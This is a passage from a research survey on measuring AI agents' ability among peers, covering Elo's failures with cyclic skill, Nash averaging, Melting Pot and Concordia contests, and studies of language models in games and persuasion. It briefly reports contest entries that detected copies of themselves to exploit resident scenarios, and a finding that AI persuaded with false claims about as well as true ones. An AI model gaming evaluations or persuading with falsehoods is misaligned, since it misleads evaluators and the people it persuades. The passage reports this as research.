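Elo assumes that skill is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. The last column of the table shows what happens if someone enters a second copy of C, which wins half its games against the first.

| Agent | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Average with two copies of C |
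|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 90% | 10% | 50% | 37% |
| B | 10% | – | 90% | 50% | 63% |
| C | 90% | 10% | – | 50% | 50% |

At first all three have the same average, so they get the same Elo rating, and the formula predicts 50% for every match, which is wrong by 40 percentage points each time. Adding the copy changes the averages of A and B, although neither agent has changed. B's average rises to about 63% because it now has two opponents it usually beats, and A's falls to about 37% because it now has two it usually loses to.

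The ratings become even more misleading. If every pair plays equally often, B ends up about 144 points above A, and the formula predicts that B will beat A 70% of the time, even though A still beats B 90% of the time. Someone who wanted to promote B could enter more copies of C and push B's average win rate towards 90%.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) reports a cycle among real Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the other version beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues then gave each program two more numbers to represent its place in such cycles, and the extended formula predicted the right winner in all three. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that adding copies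 of a program can still distort the extended ratings.

### Nash averaging

To deal with copies, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed choosing the opponents' weights with another game. Two imaginary players each choose an agent or a random mixture of agents. A player's payoff is the expected log-odds that its agent wins, which is 2.2 for a 90% chance of winning, 0 for an even chance and −2.2 for a 10% chance. The Nash equilibrium of this game is a mixture of agents that no agent beats on average. An agent's Nash average is its expected log-odds against that mixture.

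In the original cycle, the equilibrium gives each agent a weight of 1/3. Agent A gains 2.2 × 1/3 against B and loses the same amount against C, so its Nash average is 0. B and C also have Nash averages of 0.

Adding the copy makes many equilibria possible, since any division of C's weight between the two copies will do. The method takes the one that spreads the weight most evenly, known as the maximum-entropy equilibrium. A and B keep 1/3 each, and the copies get 1/6 each. A's result is now

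2.2 × 1/3 − 2.2 × 1/6 − 2.2 × 1/6 = 0

B's result is also 0, so the copy makes no difference. Adding agents that everyone beats doesn't change the scores either, because those agents get no weight. If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and each agent's score depends only on its result against that agent.

Adding an agent that isn't a duplicate can still change the ratings. If only A and B enter, A gets all the weight and B scores −2.2. When C enters, all three score 0, although A and B play exactly as before. Nash averaging therefore removes the effect of duplicates, but the scores still depend on which agents take part. Small changes in the results can also cause large changes in the weights. In one example from Balduzzi and colleagues, two agents share the weight equally until a tiny change in the results gives all of it to one of them.

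The same method works for fixed tasks, with one imaginary player choosing agents and the other choosing the tasks on which they do worst. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to published results for 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. The human baseline tied for first place, although several programs had seemed better than people. The researchers concluded that the collection contains too many games that suit current programs. A plain average over tasks therefore has a similar weakness to one over opponents, since adding tasks of one kind favours the agents that are good at them.

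But according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Nash averaging may base an agent's score on just a few tasks even when far more data is available. It also ignores copies of a task, so a tester can't repeat an important task to make it count more.

### Exploitability

Another way to keep a score from depending on who enters the contest is to consider every possible opponent. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a strategy's exploitability is how far its result falls below the equilibrium result when it plays against the opponent best able to beat it.

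In matching pennies, a player at equilibrium wins half the rounds. If an agent chooses α 90% of the time, an opponent can limit it to winning 10% of rounds, so its exploitability is 0.4. A player that tosses a fair coin has an exploitability of 0, and every deterministic program has the maximum, 0.5, because its diagonal opponent beats it in every round.

Like an absolute score, exploitability does not depend on the other entrants, but it measures performance against opponents rather than on fixed tasks. It covers only the worst case, so the coin-tosser gets a perfect result, and an agent's most dangerous opponent is not necessarily its peer.

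Exploitability is also hard to calculate for a complicated game, because the tester has to find the best reply to the agent. In practice, testers train opponents or invite people to play against the agent, and its worst result so far gives only a lower bound on its exploitability. People found exploits in OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, and the developers of AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program, trained agents specifically to find its weaknesses.

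### Skill ladders that contain cycles

Elo would be adequate if cycles were rare, but almost useless if most games were like rock-paper-scissors. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that games people enjoy combine differences in overall skill with cycles among players of similar skill. The strongest players differ little in style, as do the weakest. Players in between have many styles, each good against some and bad against others, so the range of styles is widest in the middle, like a spinning top.

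"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that very long cycles exist in any game that lets players send each other enough information through their moves while both can still win or lose. In the proof, each strategy uses its opening moves to signal an identification number. Once both players know the numbers, they look up the assigned winner in a shared table and play to produce that result. The table can contain any pattern of results, including one long cycle. Tic-tac-toe has room for 47 such strategies, and Go for at least 2^1000. No sensible player would use them, so the proof is little evidence of how often cycles affect real matches.

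Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 agents for each of several games by varying how far a search program looked ahead, and included some that tried to lose. They grouped the agents by finding an equilibrium mixture, setting aside the agents in it, and repeating this with the rest. In all nine real games they studied, including Connect Four and StarCraft II, the groups were largest at middling skill. In Blotto, a game from the theoretical literature in which players divide their forces between battlefields, the groups kept growing as skill increased, because strong play requires mixing more and more strategies.

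Records of human games show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports it for games from two online chess servers, and *JiangJun* (2023) for more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Both count three-way cycles like the one between A, B and C. Part of the pattern follows from arithmetic, though, because an agent that beats 95 of 100 others and loses to 5 can belong to at most 95 × 5 = 475 such cycles, while one that beats 50 and loses to 50 can belong to as many as 2,500. This affects the grouping method less, as Blotto shows.

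Ratings predict the winner well when the players are at different skill levels. When two players have equal ratings, the prediction is always 50%, but the outcome may depend mostly on how their styles match. Measuring how well an agent does against its peers therefore requires a varied set of opponents at its own level, and agents of middling skill need the most varied set.

### Rating language models by games

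Games have become a popular way to compare language models because the opponents improve along with the models, so the test does not become too easy. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which models play chess, poker and Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify hidden werewolves by discussion and voting.

In chess, each pair of models played 40 games, and the researchers set the lowest model's rating to 0. Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 1,325, GPT-5.2 reached 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 236. A lead of 1,325 points implies odds of about 2,000 to 1, far more than 40 games could measure directly, so the figure depends on results against models in between and on the assumption that skill is transitive. To tie the ratings to an outside scale, the researchers also matched models against the chess program Stockfish at several levels, but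 they say this is less reliable beyond the range those levels cover.

The poker contest comes closer to testing how models respond to one another. Two models play 100 hands in a row with access to a record of all earlier hands, and each sees the other's cards after every hand. They are instructed to play the theoretically optimal strategy by default and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. To reduce the effect of luck, they replay each series of deals with seats and cards swapped, for a total of 20,000 hands per pair.

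Werewolf has teams and unequal roles, so a simple win rate would partly reflect which roles a model happened to get. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore used about 31,000 games to estimate each model's skill in each role.

A model can rank high in one kind of game and low in another. *SocialGym* (2026) rated ten models on 18 competitive games, and the overall ratings clearly separated 38 of the 45 pairs. But in games like matching pennies, where players choose from a small table of payoffs, five pairs were clearly in the opposite order. The small model Gemma3-4B came second in these games, and the larger Gemma3-12B came last. Negotiation games hardly distinguished nine of the ten models, whose ratings were within 27 points of each other. The spread of ratings was more than three times as large in open-ended games as in single-round games, which may mean that differences between models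 take time to appear.

Other recent contests use different formulas. *Agent Island* (2026) covers 999 multiplayer games between 49 models. It gives each model a strength λ and predicts that A will finish ahead of B with probability λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). This extends the idea behind Elo to games with more than two players. GPT-5.5 was clearly first, and most of the other models had similar strengths. The organisers removed some weak or expensive models during the contest, so models that played at different times may have faced different opponents.

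In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025), language models set each other challenges with answers that a program can check. Opponents influence each other's results only by choosing the questions. The tournament rates models with TrueSkill, which records an estimate of each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. Recording the uncertainty helps when a model has played few games, but it does not remove the problem of cycles.

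Ratings are harder to protect against copies in games where players' interests partly coincide. *Chicken*, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight, has three equilibria. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that adding a copy of one action can change which equilibrium the maximum-entropy rule selects, and so change the ratings. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) gives a method that resists copies with any number of players and any mixture of shared and opposed interests. It replaces the Nash equilibrium with a joint plan in which no player would gain by switching in advance to a single fixed choice. These ratings always exist and are unique, but they still depend on which distinct agents take part.

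Ratings from contests suit cooperation poorly. If two partners both learn to work together better, neither has beaten the other, so there is no result to update an Elo rating with. *SocialGym* left its cooperative games out of the ratings and reported win rates for them, although the organisers of the Concordia contest used Elo to rank agents on tasks that call for cooperation.

### An attempt to join the two kinds

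Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, tried to include both kinds of measure in one practical scheme. They adapted the universal intelligence measure by replacing the set of all computable environments with games written in a special description language. A game's complexity is the length of its description plus the logarithm of its running time, and the test draws simpler games more often. The agent may practise each game, within a time limit, until it announces that it is ready, and only results after that count.

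Games for one agent produce an absolute score. They can include a fixed opponent, such as Deep Blue, but the length of the opponent's program and its computing time then count towards the game's complexity. Schaul and colleagues present this as an advantage, because stronger opponents automatically make a game more complex. But the weight objection applies here too, because a game drawn at random will almost never have an opponent with a long program.

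One reply to the general complaint about simple games is that if every able agent does equally well in them, the harder games decide the ranking, however little weight they have. This is correct for exact scores, where any difference is enough to put one agent ahead. But a real test estimates the score from a limited sample of games, so it can't detect differences in games outside that sample.

For games that test two or more players at once, the scheme produces a separate, relative measure, such as an Elo rating. Schaul and colleagues say this measure may describe an agent's abilities more richly than the absolute score but is "not quite as objective". They do not combine the two into one number, and doing so seems difficult because an Elo rating has no natural zero and depends on which other players take part.

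A more recent attempt, Hongler and Emil's *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (2025), uses games scored by a language model. The score depends on the probability the model assigns to a piece of text. For example, a player might have to write a hint that makes a later passage less surprising, or a story whose ending is coherent but unexpected. Hongler and Emil also describe how to select a finite set of games as a benchmark for a given range of abilities. The games can have one player or several. Using a fixed model as the judge makes the scoring consistent, but an agent's result in a competitive game still depends on its opponent.

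### Choosing between an absolute score and a rating

Two beginners who play each other each win about half their games, and so do two grandmasters. Results among peers can't show how able they are unless some of them also play outsiders. If every agent in a contest improved by the same amount, the ratings would stay the same. A C-test could measure that improvement in bits, but it could not predict whether one of those agents would beat another at poker.

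Testing every agent against the same fixed panel of opponents is a compromise between absolute scores and contest ratings. An agent's score doesn't depend on who else enters that year, and the panel can include agents that learn and respond. But someone has to choose the panel, and its members are peers only for agents of roughly their own ability. As agents improve, the panel becomes too easy, and replacing its members breaks the comparison with earlier results unless some agents play both the old and new panels. Even then, the comparison is uncertain when results form cycles, since an agent may do better against the new panel only because its style works well against those opponents.

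## Tests that separate the rules from the co-players

Testers who use a fixed panel of opponents can vary the opponents and the game separately, by putting the same players into many games or many kinds of player into the same game. The universal intelligence measure instead treats a game and everyone in it as a single program.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) starts from Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence and splits the environment into rules and co-players. It defines an agent's cooperative intelligence as its ability to achieve goals under a wide range of rules and with a wide range of co-players, and concentrates on goals that bring mutual gains. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page uses a slightly different definition, under which an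 agent achieves its goals in ways that also promote social welfare. The difference matters when mutual gains harm others, as when two companies fix prices together and their customers lose.

A co-player's weight then no longer depends on the length of its program, as in Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's definition of social intelligence. Smith and colleagues' formula scores one scenario at a time, so whoever assembles the test must still choose the weights.

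### Residents and visitors

Smith and colleagues call the rules of a situation its substrate. The substrate determines what each player can observe and do, and what happens as a result. The co-players make up the background population. A scenario combines a substrate, a strategy for the background population, and one of two modes:

- In a resident scenario, most of the players are copies of the agent under test, and a minority come from the background population.
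- In a visitor scenario, most of the players come from the background population, and the agent under test is in the minority.

Resident and visitor scenarios draw on evolutionary game theory, which studies whether a common strategy can withstand rare newcomers. A resident scenario tests whether copies of the agent keep cooperating when cooperative outsiders join them, and whether selfish outsiders can exploit them. A visitor scenario with cooperative co-players tests whether the agent can recognise and adopt a group's conventions.

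For example, suppose five drivers share some narrow roads. Every pair of drivers meets once a day, and both earn 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they don't. One agent always keeps left. Another keeps left on the first day and then copies what most of the other drivers did the day before. The background drivers always keep right. The average rewards per meeting over 20 days are as follows.

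| Agent | With four copies of itself | As a resident, with three copies and one background driver | As a visitor, with four background drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps left | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Copies the majority | 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The two agents do equally well with copies of themselves and as residents. As a visitor, the first agent fails at every meeting, while the second loses only the first day. A test that used only self-play would rank them equal.

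### Problems that other learners create

In a hypothetical one-player version of Go, the player places black stones on a 19 × 19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and a player who has discovered this has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns this into real Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

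In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), Leibo, Hughes and colleagues use this example to argue that other learning agents can supply harder and harder problems while the rules stay simple. When one player finds a better strategy, its opponent faces a new problem, and solving it creates another problem for the first player. They call such a sequence an autocurriculum. Autocurricula could save AI researchers much of the work of inventing new environments.

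Cooperation can also produce such sequences. A village that overuses its pasture might appoint guards, but then each villager would prefer that others pay for them, and someone must watch the guards.

The problems don't always get harder. In rock-paper-scissors, players may move from rock to paper to scissors and back without learning anything new. Leibo and colleagues note that successful self-play programs usually avoid such loops by training against many older versions of themselves as well as the latest one.

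If the argument is right, program length is a poor guide to how hard an environment is. Suppose the rules of Go and a learning algorithm take 5,000 bits in total, and the algorithm practises against itself before playing the agent. Raising the number of practice games from 10^3 to 10^9 takes only a few more bits but could turn a beginner into a master. The universal intelligence measure would give both opponents almost the same weight. Adding the logarithm of total running time to the program length would penalise the master by only about 20 bits for a millionfold increase in practice.

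This removes one reason to expect stronger opponents to have lower weights. The weight objection still applies to the measure, because even the beginner's environment has a weight below 10^(−1,505).

### Melting Pot

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a test in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* by training agents to serve as co-players for other agents. The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, most with around eight players. In one substrate, Clean Up, players are rewarded for harvesting berries but not for cleaning the river, and the berries stop growing if nobody cleans it.

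The designers gave the background players, or bots, special rewards to produce particular behaviours. For example, one bot in Clean Up cleans only if others do. Developers can train their own agents in a substrate for as long as they like, but never with the bots. When the test begins, the agents therefore know the rules but not the other players. An agent's score is the average reward of its copies, excluding the bots.

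The researchers trained three learning programs in two versions, a selfish one that received its own reward and a "prosocial" one that shared rewards with the other players. In two substrates where players must coordinate, the prosocial versions of two programs did about as well in training as the selfish versions but scored closer to random play in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random.

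The researchers also trained some agents directly on the test scenarios to estimate the best possible scores. In some competitive scenarios, these agents did worse than agents that had never trained against the bots. The bots were too strong for a beginner to learn from, whereas agents in self-play had faced opponents that improved at the same pace. This fits the earlier argument about autocurricula.

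*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and let players have different roles. A later contest tested entries from 23 teams on 51 scenarios the teams had not seen. The winner used a separate hand-written policy for each substrate.

*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the contest had rewarded social skill. The designers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it seemed to require, such as reciprocity or following conventions, and the paper used these labels and the scores to estimate each entry's abilities. The top entries did especially well in scenarios labelled as requiring no social abilities, and some lower-scoring entries appeared better at reciprocity and following conventions. The top entries may therefore have gained much of their advantage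 in scenarios that did not require cooperation.

These estimates are only as good as the labels. Some of the original 16 labels always appeared together, and others were associated with higher scores, even though a demand should make a scenario harder. The researchers kept the seven distinct labels that were associated with lower scores.

### The 2024 Concordia contest

Smith and colleagues applied the same approach to language models in a contest at NeurIPS 2024, a major AI conference. The contest used Concordia, where agents describe in ordinary language what they want to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens, as in a tabletop role-playing game. The contest had five substrates.

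| Substrate | Situation |
|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma |
| Pub Coordination | Friends want to meet but prefer different pubs, some of which may be closed |
| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over prices |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers choose between striking for higher pay and continuing to earn wages |
| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and need their own people's support |

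Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small language model from 2024, so that teams with more money could not use a better one. Participants wrote the code that controlled how each agent used the model, including what it remembered and which questions it considered before acting. They could practise on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the final agents on 14 new ones. There were 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent.

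The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (lowest possible) to 1 (highest). Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Scores were ten to twenty percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. In the logs, agents also lost track of their goals, made selfish decisions and departed from their intended strategies. Several participants reported much better results on the public scenarios than on the new ones, which may indicate overfitting.

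Much of this may reflect the weakness of the model, so we can infer little about current systems from the scores. The rankings are more useful for judging the method. The organisers first calculated Elo ratings for all the agents, then had the top five and the baseline play one another.

| Agent | First rating | Rating in the final |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1588 | 1433 |
| Fluffy Agent | 1577 | 1538 |
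| Super Agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| CGCAL | 1564 | 1561 |
| Loss Aversion Agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

CGCAL, which looked for common ground while tracking its own expected profit, rose from fourth place to first. MegaMind, which chose between several "expert" personalities according to the situation, fell from first to last. The top five had started nearly tied, within 26 points of each other, so some reordering was likely. More surprisingly, MegaMind finished below a baseline that had been 111 points behind it. But three other ranking methods put MegaMind fourth and the baseline last, so the final is only weak evidence that success with the organisers' co-players does not predict success with other strong agents.

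Two teams tried to exploit the resident scenarios. One agent looked for copies of itself to cooperate with, and another changed strategy depending on whether it seemed to be among likely allies. In the first ranking, these agents placed 20th and 23rd out of 26, counting the baseline.

### Newer models in mixed groups

Newer models can still fail when a single co-player changes. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe may destroy everything they have kept.

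Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game. Almost every copy contributed exactly 2 units per round, which left no margin for error. When the researchers replaced one copy with Qwen3-235B, which usually contributes nothing in the last round, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, because a single missing contribution leaves the pool at 118. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which tend to contribute slightly more than their share, could still reach the target with Qwen3-235B in the group.

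Huynh and colleagues also placed each of five models with five scripted partners. The models earned the most they could in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those the best strategy was to contribute a fair share, which most of the models usually did anyway. The instructions never told the models to maximise their own payoff, so this may not be a failure. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 also kept contributing large amounts after the outcome was settled, which is harder to explain, though the researchers note that the models had to calculate the pool's total themselves and might have made mistakes.

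In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. They scored the models on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The models averaged 0.59 when they had the same partner in every round. They averaged 0.32 or less when partners changed every round, even though they could see how each new partner had behaved before. An agent that can sustain cooperation with one partner may therefore be much worse at establishing it with a series of strangers.

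Another contest, *MindGames* (2026), used several games to test how well language models attribute beliefs to others when information is hidden, and how well they model their opponents.

### What the designers have to choose

Separating the rules from the co-players gives able co-players enough weight to matter, but it relies on the designers' judgement. Smith and colleagues divide the strategies in each scenario into cooperative and non-cooperative ones beforehand, and score an agent by how many players end up cooperating. They point out that this avoids the notoriously difficult problem of comparing one person's welfare with another's. But the designers still have to decide whose gains count. In the labour scenario, for example, workers who strike are cooperating with one another at their boss's expense.

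The contest scored agents on their individual results and relied on the scenarios to reward cooperation. If the designers misjudge a scenario, a selfish agent can score well. Tešić and colleagues suspected a similar weakness in Melting Pot.

The choice of co-players matters just as much. Tewolde and colleagues argue that in games where players' interests partly conflict, testers can measure an agent's performance only relative to some population of co-players. Even co-players from the same company may behave very differently from one generation to the next. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found that GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and the later GPT-5 Nano only 1.5%. Google's models moved in the opposite direction, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Updating the co-players could therefore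 change an agent's score a great deal even if the agent stayed the same.

Co-players may also be much weaker than the agent being tested. The agent can learn that a bot follows a convention, such as cleaning the river only when others do, but the bot won't notice that it is being studied and deliberately mislead the agent. Leibo and colleagues expected Melting Pot to improve as designers added newer agents to the background populations. The Concordia final did this more directly by using the best entries as one another's co-players, so it came closer to a test against peers than the first stage did.

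A fixed population also can't learn from one game to the next. A bot may react to events within a game, but an agent that finds a weakness in it can exploit it in every later game. Tewolde and colleagues partly address this by simulating a population in which models that earn more become more common, as if users were switching to them. In a game where players could agree on contracts to fund a public good, Qwen3-30B came second of six when all the models were equally common, but fifth after the population adapted.

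This simulation changes only the proportions of the models, not how each one plays, so an agent can keep exploiting any model that remains common. To test an agent against co-players that learn, testers could give every agent the same group of learners at the same stage of training and let the learners adapt over many games. The agent's score would then depend partly on how quickly those learners adapted.

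## Whether general ability carries over to dealing with peers

Tests with many kinds of co-player take a lot of resources, and the results depend on which co-players the designers choose. Testers could skip them if ability on ordinary tasks predicted success with peers, as scores on IQ puzzles predict academic performance. The universal intelligence measure might then rank agents correctly even though games against able opponents barely affect the score. Nobody can compute the measure exactly, so evidence for such a link has to come from studies that compare ordinary problem-solving with performance among peers.

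### Children and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) report the study of children and chimpanzees that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe cited. The study tested whether people simply have more general intelligence than other apes. If so, children should do better on every kind of task. If people have instead evolved special skills for learning from one another, young children should be ahead only on social tasks.

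The researchers tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on 16 tasks. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and using another individual's signals to find a reward. Children and chimpanzees got about 68% of the physical trials right, and orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the two ape species 33–36%.

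Chimpanzees did better than orangutans on the physical tasks but no better on the social tasks. The tie between children and chimpanzees depended partly on the mix of physical tasks, because chimpanzees were better at adding quantities and using the stick, and children at most of the tasks about cause and effect.

In *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, de Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) objected that a human experimenter had tested every subject, so only the children were dealing with their own species. The children also had a parent beside them and received spoken instructions. Herrmann and colleagues replied that the parents and instructions would have helped with the physical tasks too. They had chosen social tasks on which apes did about as well with people as with other apes, where earlier research existed. The children were also shyer with the experimenter than the apes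 were. These points make it less likely that the experimenter's species explains the whole gap between children and apes on the social tasks, but only a test with ape partners could rule that out.

The tests may also miss some differences in ability between species. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much like apes. The similar scores could instead mean that these monkeys and apes have similar abilities.

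Differences between species also don't show whether individuals who are good at physical tasks tend to be good at social ones. According to *A Modular Mind?*, Herrmann and colleagues later studied individual differences and found that a single general factor could not account for chimpanzees' scores across the tasks. This is evidence against a single ability behind performance on all the tasks, but physical and social skills could still be related.

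None of these tasks included a peer. The experimenter was an adult human who followed a set procedure and did not compete with the subject. Success usually meant finding a reward or solving a problem.

### People working alone and with a partner

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimated separately how well people solve problems alone and how well they solve them with an AI system. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by 16.

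The models' own scores were a poor guide to how useful they were as partners. The 32-point gap between them shrank to about six points when each worked with a human. *ChatBench*, which supplied the data, likewise reports that a model's accuracy alone does not predict its accuracy with a user.

People's solo ability was a better guide to their ability alongside AI, but how much better is uncertain. The correlation between the two was 0.34, so solo ability accounted for about 12% of the variation in joint ability. Among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three, the correlation was 0.64, or about 41% of the variation. The higher figure comes from measuring solo ability more precisely, so the link may be fairly strong, though more than half of the variation remains unexplained.

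Perspective-taking explains a little of the variation in joint ability that solo ability does not predict. Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate people's messages for signs that the writer was considering what the AI knew and could do. These ratings had a correlation of 0.22 with this remaining variation, so they accounted for about 5% of it. People also got better answers from the AI on questions where they showed more perspective-taking than usual.

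The perspective-taking ratings predicted success with AI more strongly than success working alone. The estimated link with solo success was also positive, though its range of uncertainty included zero, so perspective-taking might help a little there too. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that the ratings come from people's own messages. A clear, detailed message can produce a better answer even if its writer never thought about the AI's point of view.

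Interaction itself seems to matter. The same method was applied to 1,621 people who had received written AI advice but could not discuss it. When the advice was wrong, they did worse than people without advice. In the conversations, however, people improved even on questions the AI could not answer alone.

The AI was at best an approximate peer, somewhat better or worse than the average person depending on the model. It responded to each message, but Riedl and Weidmann think the humans did most of the adapting. Success meant a correct answer, so the partners had no conflicting interests. Riedl and Weidmann also cite earlier research on human teams, including a 2021 study by Weidmann and Deming, which found that perspective-taking predicts how well people perform in teams but not how well they perform alone. Those teammates were closer to being peers, but they also shared a goal.

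### Language models in strategy games

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested whether success in some games predicts success in others. It used 50 newly generated betting games, loosely similar to poker, so that language models could not rely on strategies they had seen in training. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches. Their ranking closely matched their results in six other games, including a market and a negotiation, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would mean the same order).

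This shows that skill carries over from one contest to another, but not that skill at tasks without an opponent carries over to contests. Shadarevian and colleagues came closer to testing that by comparing their ranking with LMArena, which ranks chatbots' general ability by people's votes on their answers. LMArena predicted results in the six games less well. When the researchers controlled for LMArena scores, results in the betting games still had a correlation of 0.90 with results in the new games, though with only ten models the plausible range was 0.34 to 1.00. The betting games therefore seem to measure something that LMArena doesn't, although people's votes are not a pure measure of problem-solving.

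They may measure planning more than understanding of an opponent. The gap between strong and weak models was larger in games where the best move depended on how the rest of the deal would unfold than in games where it depended on who the opponent was. Models that wrote more about the opponent in their reasoning did not gain extra chips in the games where the opponent mattered most.

A further experiment suggests that working out an opponent's strategy is harder for the models than replying to it. The models played against fixed programs, and in five games the researchers could calculate the best reply to each program. On a scale from 0 for the worst reply to 1 for the best, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 when it did not know the program's strategy and about 1 when it did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.71 and about 1 in the same two conditions.

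Many of the opponents in the main tournament were peers, but they had little chance to adapt, because each match was a single deal and the models had no memory of earlier deals. The strongest models almost always gave the same answer in situations where a player at equilibrium would randomise. On the games that the researchers could solve, the best models still broke even against equilibrium play, and their predictability seemed to do little harm to their results. Nobody tested whether an opponent with a memory could learn to exploit that predictability over a long series.

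These correlations also depend on how widely the models range in ability. Llama-3.3-70B finished about two chips per game behind the next-worst model, and almost any test would put such a model near the bottom. Peers have roughly equal ability by definition, so their general scores differ little and predict results much less well. If the correlation between general ability and success in games were 0.9 across all models, it would fall to about 0.46 among models with a quarter of the spread in general ability, assuming a linear relationship with the same unexplained variation.

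Results from other games are mixed. In *SocialGym*, ten models ranked almost the same on the six hidden-role games as on all 18 competitive games, with a rank correlation of 0.96, though the 18 included those six. But *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), a replication of an earlier negotiation test, found that a game that was hard for one model could be easy for another. The Concordia contest can't be used to compare models, because Smith and colleagues gave every agent the same underlying model.

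### Competing to persuade someone else

General-purpose models have beaten people with exceptional social skills at one task, text-based persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several language models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Each persuader exchanged messages with a member of the public, who rated a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000, but AI still moved people's ratings by 4.6 points more.

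The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, study their own earlier conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters did not improve significantly, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed. Normally it wrote about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in 95 seconds.

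AI's lead therefore seems to have come mainly from supplying more information, rather than from understanding the other person better. The universal intelligence measure would not capture the part of this advantage that comes from speed, because its environments do not advance until the agent acts. Even so, matching trained champions at human speed is a strong result for models that also do mathematics and write code.

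In a separate experiment, professional fundraisers and AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation on another subject, the fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, when people made a new decision about donating, this difference was no longer detectable. AI's effect on political opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but it was still larger than the human persuaders' effect.

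The debaters were strong rivals, but they never argued with the AI. The debaters and the AI each tried to persuade a third person, who could respond but was not trying to win. Coaching gave the debaters a chance to adapt to the AI, but the AI did not learn from them. Success meant changing someone's mind, whether or not that was good for them. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and people could hardly tell true claims from false ones.

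### The same model with and without peers

Another approach keeps general ability constant by giving one model the same work with and without other agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) did this with up to five recent models in four simulated settings. In one condition, a single agent acted for all the users. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. These agents all ran on the same model, so they were peers serving different users.

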